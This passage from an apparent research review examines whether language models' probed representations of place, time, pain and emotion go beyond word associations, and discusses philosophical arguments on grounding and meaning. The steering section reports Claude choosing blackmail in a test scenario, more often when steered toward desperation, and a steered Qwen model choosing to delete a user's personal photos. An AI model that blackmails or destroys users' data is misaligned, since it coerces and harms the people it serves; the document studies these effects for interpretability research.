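| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
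| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors predict years of death better than Pythia and about as well as Llama-2. They match Pythia's R² on places, but their typical error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on a few very large errors, so two methods can have the same R² even if one is usually much more precise.

The words that track location in GloVe are often not geographical terms. Names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west are closer to American universities such as "purdue" and "baylor". This fits the theory that word counts yield maps because many words with regional associations each carry a little information about location.

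### How much of the map is a list of countries

If each place's true country is known, guessing that country's average position gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. Knowing the century in which someone died gives an R² of 1.00 for the year, to two decimal places. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage over GloVe comes from sorting items into the right country or century.

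A real map should also put places in the right order within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted years and the true years was only 0.12.

In another analysis, more favourable to the models, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country. A new probe on the remainder had an R² near zero because it could no longer identify the country, but it ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After Barenholtz also removed what the averaged word vectors could account for, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 has geographical information finer than the country, and the averaged word vectors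 explain only part of it. The ordinary probe probably makes poor use of this information because identifying the country reduces its errors much more.

Barenholtz then left whole continents out of the probes' training. With every representation, the probes did worse than guessing the average position of the test places. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. In the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 153 degrees, nearly halfway around the globe.

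This is a much harder test than leaving out one country, whose neighbours remain in the training data. A probe that has seen hardly any places in the western hemisphere has to extrapolate to them. Even a probe that places them in the right direction can get a negative R² if the distance is wrong, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's test. The failure therefore removes a reason for thinking that Llama-2 has a map, but doesn't prove that it has none. When whole periods were left out of the training data for time, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, against −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors. Those scores are poor, but only the language models did better than guessing the average date.

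Barenholtz states several limits. Llama-2-7B is a small model, and larger ones may contain more than coarse sorting. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because someone has already matched each name to the right article, while a language model must work out which Paris the text means. The articles also come from Wikipedia, as do the place names. A static baseline has no bearing on experiments that change a model's activations, so the results for the time and space neurons still stand. The conclusion is only that accurate decoding doesn't by itself distinguish a map from word associations.

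### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction for pain in the activations of 25 open models, 11 of them base models. They wrote 200 sentences. Half were about pain, which included grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and half were about fear, anger, bodily sensations and other things people might confuse with pain. The direction was essentially the average activation for the painful sentences minus the average for the others. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen painful sentence lies further along it than a randomly chosen control, where chance is 0.5. On sentences not used to calculate the direction, scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the models, and base models did about as well as post-trained ones.

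Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences with averaged word vectors. Independent reviewers had earlier tested simpler features, such as keywords, which reached 0.73 at best, and concluded that the result did not depend on words. A keyword list was too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. The averaged word vectors did have trouble telling pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction separated these in all 25 language models.

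*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained assistant from Anthropic. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and was told never to use the word for the emotion or a direct synonym. The direction for each emotion came from comparing the average activation over its stories with the average over the rest. The ban on naming the emotion was meant to make the direction capture the concept and not the word. But one of the sample stories for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him, and who faces arrest. As Barenholtz points out, many of the words in such a story often appear near "desperate".

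The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. On topics left out of training, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Directions computed from the twelve emotion words alone identified it for 28% to 33%. The ban therefore removed the word "desperate" but left many of the words that usually appear with it.

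In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the original analysis on a base model, Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Hollowell compared the activations about two-thirds of the way through the network with an average of the fixed token vectors that Gemma starts from. The comparison used human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is and how much arousal it involves, which is high for panic and low for boredom.

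| Correlation with human ratings | Average of token vectors | Activations at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The directions for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96 before the first layer. Much of the arrangement of emotions is therefore in the word vectors, while the network seems to compute arousal. Hollowell is cautious about the arousal result because it showed up only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

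### Changing the situation and keeping the words

One way to reduce the influence of wording is to keep it nearly constant while changing what it describes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with graded scenarios. In one, a user tells Claude how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they have taken, and only the number changes. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, Claude's activations moved further along the "afraid" direction and back along the "calm" direction.

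Averaged word vectors can't properly test a result like this, as Barenholtz acknowledges, because the sentences are almost the same. The larger number is alarming only together with the drug's name, the unit and some information about safe doses. But big numbers might still have alarming associations of their own, so a control should put similar numbers into a harmless sentence, such as one about how many steps the user walked that day.

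Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar test for pain. They had already found that the pain direction responds when a user insults or manipulates the model but not when the user describes their own suffering. The gap between the two was 1.03 standard deviations in the language models and between −0.44 and 0.30 in four static embeddings. They then rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". Average scores for the three types of hostile conversation ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 before the change and from −0.15 to 0.19 after it. Each type scored lower in at least 22 of the 25 models.

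So the activations reflect who insulted whom, which a bag of words can't express. The test doesn't show that the model represents pain as its own. Tagliabue and colleagues took the measurement just before the model replies, and they note that the direction could represent the pain of whoever is speaking at that point. That would make sense for a system trained to predict text, because in a transcript, a person who has just been insulted usually writes the next line, and their feelings affect what they write.

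### Steering emotions and pain

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in a test scenario that gave it the opportunity to blackmail someone. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that Claude did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% of the time with the direction for "desperate" added, and never with "calm" added. Steering also changed Claude's preferences, according to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026). The directions therefore affect what Claude does, but its post-training may partly explain the link between desperation and blackmail.

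Base models respond to steering as well. Jeong steered GPT-2, a base model with 124 million parameters, from an aggressive text towards calm. At a certain strength, the probability of anger that a separate program assigned to the output fell from 0.95 to 0.04. Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain direction while models continued a bland sentence, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, followed by "I feel:". As the strength increased, the continuations of both base and post-trained models went from vague discomfort to statements such as "I am a failure" and then to repetition or nonsense.

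Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but a direction made of word associations could do that too. A simple program that picks words whose vectors are close to the average of the preceding words' vectors would write sadder text if someone added the vector for "sad" to that average. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of this type for some of steering's effects on behaviour. The words models use to refuse a request differ in emotional tone from those they use to comply, so pushing the activations towards one tone directly changes the probability of refusing.

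The more informative experiments look for effects that the tone of the words wouldn't predict, and compare the direction with those for similar concepts. Tagliabue and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it has feelings, then had it choose between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other turned on a desk lamp. Without steering, the model never chose deletion. When steered with the pain direction, it chose deletion in 83% of trials, compared with 10% for a sadness direction, 7% for fear and 8% for random directions of the same length.

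Negative tone alone doesn't explain this, because fear and sadness are negative too, but it isn't clear that pain explains it either. In a follow-up with this and three similar choices, the researchers asked the steered model which button was better to press and which was worse. On 52% of the prompts, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions. Steered models were also less likely than unsteered ones to press a button described as relieving their pain with no downside. The direction has a large and specific effect on the output, but not the effect one would expect from the label "pain".

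### Learning that departs from the counts

Another approach is to follow a model through training and compare what it has learned with the word co-occurrence counts at each stage. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training "book" in a note was no more related to "book" in speech than to "giraffe".

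The test was whether a note that mentions a book makes the spoken word "book" more likely in a sentence such as "I love this ...". For each of 100 nouns, the researchers computed

G = average of log [ P(spoken word | note with the matching word) / P(spoken word | note with another word) ]

If "book" has a probability of 0.2 after a note about a book and 0.02 after a note about a toy, that comparison contributes the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. They also counted how often both tokens for each noun appeared in the same 512-token stretch of the training text and calculated how well the logarithm of this count predicted G.

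Early in training, nouns with higher counts had a higher G. Later this relationship weakened, although G kept rising. In an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a single state, the counts predicted G increasingly well, but G hardly grew. The researchers traced the effect in the newer networks to a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions. In a 12-layer model, these heads carried information from the note to the position just before the spoken word. Switching them off raised the average −log P of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads made no real difference.

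This is good evidence that the model learned a general way of looking up the matching word in the context, which a table of counts doesn't have. The weakening link with the counts is less decisive, because the researchers counted only direct co-occurrences of the two tokens for a noun, and indirect associations can be just as informative. In the experiment by Karkada and colleagues, the rest of the vocabulary was enough to restore the circle of months without the direct counts. A static embedding trained on the same transcripts would have been a tougher comparison.

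The word "grounding" in the title refers to a connection between words and the world. In the main experiment, both kinds of token come from text that people typed, so the model learned to match one vocabulary with another. Wu and colleagues also trained models on conversations about photographs, with image features from a network that had never seen any text, and found the same but somewhat weaker pattern. Those models had input from outside text, which models trained on text alone do not have.

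### Four tests for later claims

These experiments suggest four tests for any claim that a model represents a type of person, a point of view or a disputed idea.

The most basic safeguard is a static baseline, which runs the same probe on averaged static embeddings of the same texts. An older safeguard, the control task with random labels, doesn't replace it, because it measures how much the probe can memorise, not how much the words alone reveal. A probe with no capacity to memorise could still place a town in the east because its name appears alongside British spellings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared accuracy on real and random labels for ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success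 on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

The next test changes the meaning while keeping the wording nearly constant. For example, "Mum tucked me in" and "I tucked Mum in" suggest writers of very different ages. If a model's estimates of the writer's age differ in the right direction across many such pairs, word associations are unlikely to explain the difference. Tests that use stories about characters with false beliefs work on the same principle.

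Researchers can also leave whole groups of examples out of the probe's training and then test it on them. For example, they could train a probe for the writer's age on pages about school and meals, then test it on pages about football and holidays. A probe that relied on the word "homework" would fail. The result depends heavily on which group they leave out, as the difference between leaving out a country and leaving out a continent shows. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the model may contain the information in a form that the probe didn't learn to detect.

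The last test is causal intervention. Adding the direction for a child writer should make "milk" more likely relative to "wine", and it should also affect things that share little vocabulary with bedtime drinks, such as spelling and what the writer calls unfair. Random directions of the same length and directions for related properties, such as informal style, shouldn't have these effects. Steering is informative only if it meets these conditions, because it usually produces the intended change. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, steered three post-trained models with directions for 1,035 pairs of opposites and got the intended change for almost every pair.

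Passing all four tests would show that a base model uses context, infers an unstated fact and relies on that fact in its output. A model could pass them after learning from text alone, so passing would not show that it has any connection to things outside text.

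## Whether text alone can supply the meaning of a concept

A base model trained only on text could pass all four tests for a writer's age. Whether it would then have the concept of a child depends on what having a concept requires, and there are at least three accounts of that.

### Sorting, inference and reference

On one account, people have the concept of an elm if they can sort elms from beeches. Another account requires them to draw the right inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". A third requires that their word "elm" refer to elms and nothing else.

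A person can meet one of these standards and fail another. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and have no beliefs that would distinguish the two. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, which is possible only if the speaker's word "beech" refers to beeches. Such speakers therefore refer to beeches even though they can't sort the trees and can draw only a few inferences about them.

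A language model would need some input from trees, such as photographs, to sort them. A model trained only on text can at most sort descriptions of trees. To draw inferences about trees, a model needs activations and predictions that relate "elm" to "tree" and "leaf" in the right ways. Researchers can test a base model for this. Whether the model's words refer to trees may depend on where those words come from. If it does, researchers can't settle the question by measuring the model's activations.

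### Bender and Koller's argument

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which someone uses the expression. Their argument has three premises:

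1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. A learner cannot learn a relation from one side of it alone.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data, no matter how much it has. Researchers disagree about this conclusion. In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

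Bender and Koller support the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns to predict one person's replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself, which works well for small talk. When the remaining correspondent sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks the correspondent, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

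The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and a separate problem is that it could not give useful advice. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that newer models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, contrary to the prediction about advice. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that might never be detected. This octopus still could not pick out a coconut, and the intuition that its messages mean nothing remains.

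### Text that includes results

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argue that it could not run a program, because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. One objection is that real code often comes with unit tests, in which programmers write the result a piece of code should give. A learner that sees many lines like "x = 3; assert x == 3" could work out what "=" does. Ordinary text also includes results, such as comments under a recipe about how the cake turned out.

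Bender and Koller accept that unit tests would help a learner work out what code means, but reply that developers must first equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests, and that this gives the learner more than form. Their reply seems weak when the learner is a language model, because the model can treat a unit test as more text to predict, and working out what the code does makes the expected result easier to predict.

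Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied what an ideal learner could learn from such tests. Their learner can ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can give each one a number as its meaning, so that two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. To interpret "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches the first one with the same value, perhaps "8", and uses that string's place in the order as the number.

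This method fails when values depend on context, as they do for variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues built a family of programming languages in which programs check whether a number n is smaller than a constant M. M differs between languages and is infinite in one of them. If the check is true for every n up to a million, M could be infinite or just above a million, and no finite number of checks can confirm that it is infinite.

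Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions in text do not, in general, provide enough information to learn meaning. But running the programs in their proof would give the same answers as the assertions, for one value of n at a time, so a learner who could run them would face the same problem. The proof therefore seems to be as much about finite evidence as about text.

The first premise is still literally true, since a comment saying that the cake collapsed is made of words. But unit tests and comments are form that contains information about what happened outside the text, which is a reason to doubt the third premise.

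### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the second premise. They argue that reference cannot determine meaning in general, because people have concepts of things that don't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. Other concepts have a referent that explains little of their meaning. A treaty, for example, remains valid if someone destroys the paper it is written on.

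Piantadosi and Hill's longest example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, in a society of intelligent ants, consist of a scent. People can recognise all of these as stamps without having learned each case, because each is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it will be delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in such relations to other concepts. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, they slightly changed the concept of a stamp too. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, important for some concepts but not others.

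Piantadosi and Hill argue that text is a reasonable place to learn meanings, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They add that nobody can tell from a model's training data or objective alone which meanings it has. The evidence has to come from how its internal states relate to each other.

The evidence Piantadosi and Hill cite is largely about similarity. Some of it comes from static embeddings, including the axes for size and danger that Grand and colleagues studied. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Word counts can place "stamp" near "letter", but that is different from inferring that a letter without a stamp may not arrive. Piantadosi and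 Hill also mention tasks that require more than similarity, such as answering questions and continuing stories, but success on these tasks doesn't show which internal relations produced it.

Some philosophers who emphasise inference also include steps from perception to language and from language to action. For example, someone sees a cat and says "this is a cat", or hears that the stove is hot and moves a hand away. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even theories based on inference need some interaction of this kind with the world. A model trained only on text can't perceive the world or physically act in it.

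*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even the word "and" has no meaning when a model produces it. Conceptual role theory fits words like "and" best, since "and" refers to no object and simple rules govern its use, such as inferring A from "A and B". The objection must therefore concern something other than the model's lack of contact with a referent, such as whether the model intends anything by the word.

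Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture some relations between words, but consider them only a weak reflection of meaning. Much of this disagreement is about what to call "meaning". Both sides could agree that a base model relates "stamp" to "letter" and "payment" in useful ways, and that it has never had contact with a stamp.

### Recovering entailment from text

The third premise is false if one side of a relation contains information about the other. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove this for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For instance, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

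Suppose a third of writers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has exactly one, and a third that he has two. Each writes two sentences, picked at random from those they believe among "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". Only the last group has a choice, so each of their four possible texts has a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The writers who believe he has exactly one cat always write "John has a cat" twice, which adds 1/3 to the probability of that text.

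| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| two cats | a cat | 1/12 |
| two cats | two cats | 1/12 |
| a cat | two cats | 1/12 |
| a cat | a cat | 5/12 |

After "two cats", "a cat" is exactly as likely as a repetition, because everyone who believes there are two cats also believes there is a cat, but after "a cat", "two cats" is much less likely than a repetition. For writers like these, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). A learner could use this rule without seeing a cat, because the writers' beliefs shape the text, even though the learner can't observe them directly.

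Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second version for writers who weigh the new information in a sentence against the effort of producing it. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x END) = p(yy) / p(y END)

where END marks the end of the text. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

Applying this rule by counting sentences would be impractical. For four-word sentences, it would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly as many as in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. So a language model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen.

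Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this with real models, including base models such as GPT-2 and Llama-2. Their score was the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right side, which should be near zero for entailed sentences and higher for others. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score separated the two groups better than chance, but in the wrong direction, since entailed sentences scored higher.

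The researchers suggest that people are more redundant than the theory assumes, for example when they explain something. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. The theory predicts at most about 0.001%.

Shared words could also explain the reversal. An entailed sentence often repeats words from the previous sentence, and texts tend to reuse words, so word association alone could raise the score. The researchers' comparison with a sentence-length baseline doesn't rule this out. For sentences that tested "and" and "or", the score worked better in the direction the theory predicts. This may be better evidence that the models track entailment, since replacing "and" with "or" changes what follows from a sentence but hardly changes its words.

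The proofs refute the third premise as a general principle, but they recover only relations between sentences. Those relations don't determine what a word refers to, as Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone discovers chemistry, people on both planets could write the same texts about "water", but the word refers to different liquids. A learner with only the texts could learn every inference and still be unable to tell which liquid they are about.

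### Reference through other people

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form doesn't determine reference, but they deny that a speaker has to know what does determine it. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he is referring to Peano even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name "Peano" would refer to nobody.

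Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The uses of the name in a language model's training text also go back to Peano, so whether the model's own words refer depends on whether it belongs to that community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. They mention in favour of membership that models such as ChatGPT interact in linguistically ordinary ways, which is a better argument for post-trained assistants than for base models, which continue documents. But membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and it isn't clear that a model has one.

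Reference of this kind requires very little knowledge. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. So even if a base model's "elm" refers to elms, the model need not have a structured representation of them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection to the world in the model's internal states. They list five things that researchers call "grounding", including links from words to sensory images, to other words and to stored facts. They argue that only a link to the thing itself can give a state a meaning that doesn't depend on someone interpreting it. For this, the state must carry information about the thing, and evolution or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. This selection gives the state a function, just as the function of hearts is to pump blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive.

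Text can satisfy the condition about information, since most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others tell them. Selection is harder to establish, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training, which can reward accurate answers and so select states that track facts. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that post-training changes a model's internal representations much.

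Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument for base models is more tentative. The same situation can be described in many ways, so tracking the situation is more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations for whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or none. When they edited these activations to change a square from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

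Othello has strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a model's states may represent features of the world that don't match human concepts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link to the thing itself is the relevant kind of grounding, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

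The conditions may be easier to meet for facts about writers than for facts about trees. A writer's age directly affects the text, while an elm affects it only through someone who writes about it. If pretraining kept an internal state because that state tracked whether the writer was a child, the state would be about something outside the text.

### What blind people know about colour

Colour is a hard case for the idea that language can supply a concept, because nobody can touch, smell or taste it, so people blind from birth must learn about it from others. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and that they can reason about cause and effect involving colours.

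*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind people also judge similarities among visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted people do. Blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to "freedom", which nobody can perceive with the senses. This suggests that they don't simply treat visual words as abstract ones.

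*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes some gaps in blind people's knowledge of how things look. In one experiment, most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. In another, on the appearance of animals, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people also agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function.

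Blind people's answers may also follow patterns in language more closely than sighted people's. *Embodied language of emotions* compared people's associations between emotions and body parts with those in a model based on word distributions in Italian. The correlation was 0.38 for people blind from birth and 0.29 for sighted people. Both correlations are modest, and the groups' answers correlated much more strongly with each other (above 0.79).

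So a blind person can draw many of the right inferences about colour without being able to sort things by colour or match a shirt to trousers by sight. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, that person's word "red" still refers to red, just as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues (2021) in which a model trained only on text reproduced key parts of the geometry of colour space. Word counts might be enough for this, as with the circle of months.

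However, blind people have much more than text. They have felt rough and warm surfaces, they live among people who respond to colours, and they can ask questions. The experiments show that language can add a concept to a mind that already has many others, but not that it can supply all of them.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, a person whose situation is closer to a language model's. He grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text, and learns to write fairly normal messages. They presume that most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But this is an intuition about a person. Readers may accept that Izzy means something partly because they assume he wants to leave when he writes "Get me out of here!"

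### Promises, insults and mortgages

A language model's training data include some of the things that words refer to, such as promises and insults, though not physical objects such as coconuts. An email that says "I promise to pay you back on Friday" can itself be a promise, and a forum post that calls another user an idiot can be an insult. A mortgage exists because a lender and a borrower signed a document, so text can contain at least a large part of it.

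The other premises are also weaker for concepts like "mortgage". Much of what lies outside the text of a mortgage is rules about who owes what, which people state in words. Bender and Koller themselves allow that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people acquire concepts such as "democracy" and "university" through social learning, not through contact with documents or buildings.

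A text-only model can sort real examples of some concepts. It can't separate elms from beeches, but it can separate insulting messages from friendly ones, because the messages are themselves text. The text still gives it only part of each case. The same words can be an insult from a stranger and a joke from a sister, and a transcript may leave out the speakers' tone of voice and shared history. Beyond its text, a mortgage involves a house, years of payments and the possibility of losing the house.

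One objection is that being in a particular social position teaches people things that text cannot. Someone who has fallen behind on a mortgage, or who has often been the target of a particular insult, may notice things that others miss. Perhaps such people don't write most of this down, in which case more or better text would help. In a stronger version of the objection, even a complete written account would leave something out, just as a description of red doesn't let a blind person see it.

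Research on children gives some support to the idea that participation matters. Bender and Koller cite a study in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. In another, infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Language models do learn to write German from text alone, so these findings don't set a limit for them. But during pretraining, a model is never in debt or held to a promise. Piantadosi and Hill also accept that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words.

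The research on blindness suggests what text might leave out. Blind people know the colour of bananas, which others often mention, but not that bears are larger than cows, which sighted people can see and presumably seldom need to say. Similarly, a base model might know what a lender can do after a missed payment, but not what borrowers who have missed one take for granted. Researchers could test this by asking borrowers, people who have never had a mortgage and a base model the same questions, chosen because their answers rarely appear in print.

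## How closely models' concepts match human ones

Researchers have used methods from psychology to ask people and language models the same questions about simple concepts, such as "bird", "hammer" and "flower". Static embeddings also reproduce many human judgements, so a match between a model and people is weak evidence that the model has learned more than word co-occurrence until someone has run the same test on static embeddings.

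### How psychologists measure a concept

One method is to have people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard. Psychologists began collecting large numbers of these ratings in the 1950s and found that the scales overlap. As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) explain in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, people tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. Three broad dimensions account for most of the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

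A second method is to have people rate how alike two things are, or pick the odd one out of three. Researchers can use many such answers to draw a map on which similar things are close together.

Psychologists also measure typicality. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others, a difference that a list of the members doesn't show. For example, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash.

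Finally, researchers can check whether different tasks produce the same similarities between concepts. If people have a stable concept of a snake, it should be close to "lizard" and far from "hammer" whether they rate pairs for similarity, choose between words or list features.

### Ratings on 32 scales

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares language models' activations with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Respondents rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on 32 scales, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

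The main models were Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The paper doesn't say whether they were base or post-trained versions, but the prompts have the format of a chat. For each word, the researchers ran four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at one layer. They did the same for ten pairs of opposites per scale, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and computed a semantic axis:

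axis = (1/10) Σ (p_j − n_j)

Here p_j is the averaged activation for the positive word in pair j, and n_j the one for its opposite. A word with averaged activation w has this position on the axis:

position = (w · axis) / ‖axis‖

Unlike a probe, this formula doesn't use any human ratings, so its results cannot come from fitting them. The positions correlated with people's ratings on all 32 scales. The weakest correlation was above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8, and correlations were slightly higher in the small model than in the large one. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

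Much of this match may exist before the first layer. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) computed axes from the fixed token vectors of Gemma 3, a post-trained model, and compared them with ratings from the same survey. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 28 scales and 301 words. The two studies used different models, words and scales, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what the layers add.

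Gemma's token vectors aren't quite static embeddings, because the model learned them together with its other parameters. Kozlowski and Boutyline report no comparison with GloVe or word2vec, although Grand and colleagues had already recovered ratings of properties such as size and danger from those embeddings. The comparison should be easy, since the survey comes from a paper about semantic axes in static embeddings.

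### Three dimensions and spillover

Kozlowski and Boutyline also examined how the model's axes relate to each other. The cosine between two axes closely followed the correlation between the corresponding survey scales, so when people's ratings on two scales rise and fall together, the model's axes for those scales tend to point in similar directions.

The researchers then looked for the three directions that account for the most variation among the 32 axes. Three directions would account for about 9% of the variation if the axes were all at right angles to one another, but they accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. The space spanned by the three directions closely matched the corresponding space in the survey. Individually, only the first direction, evaluation, had a clear counterpart in the survey. The other two matched less well until the researchers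 rotated them.

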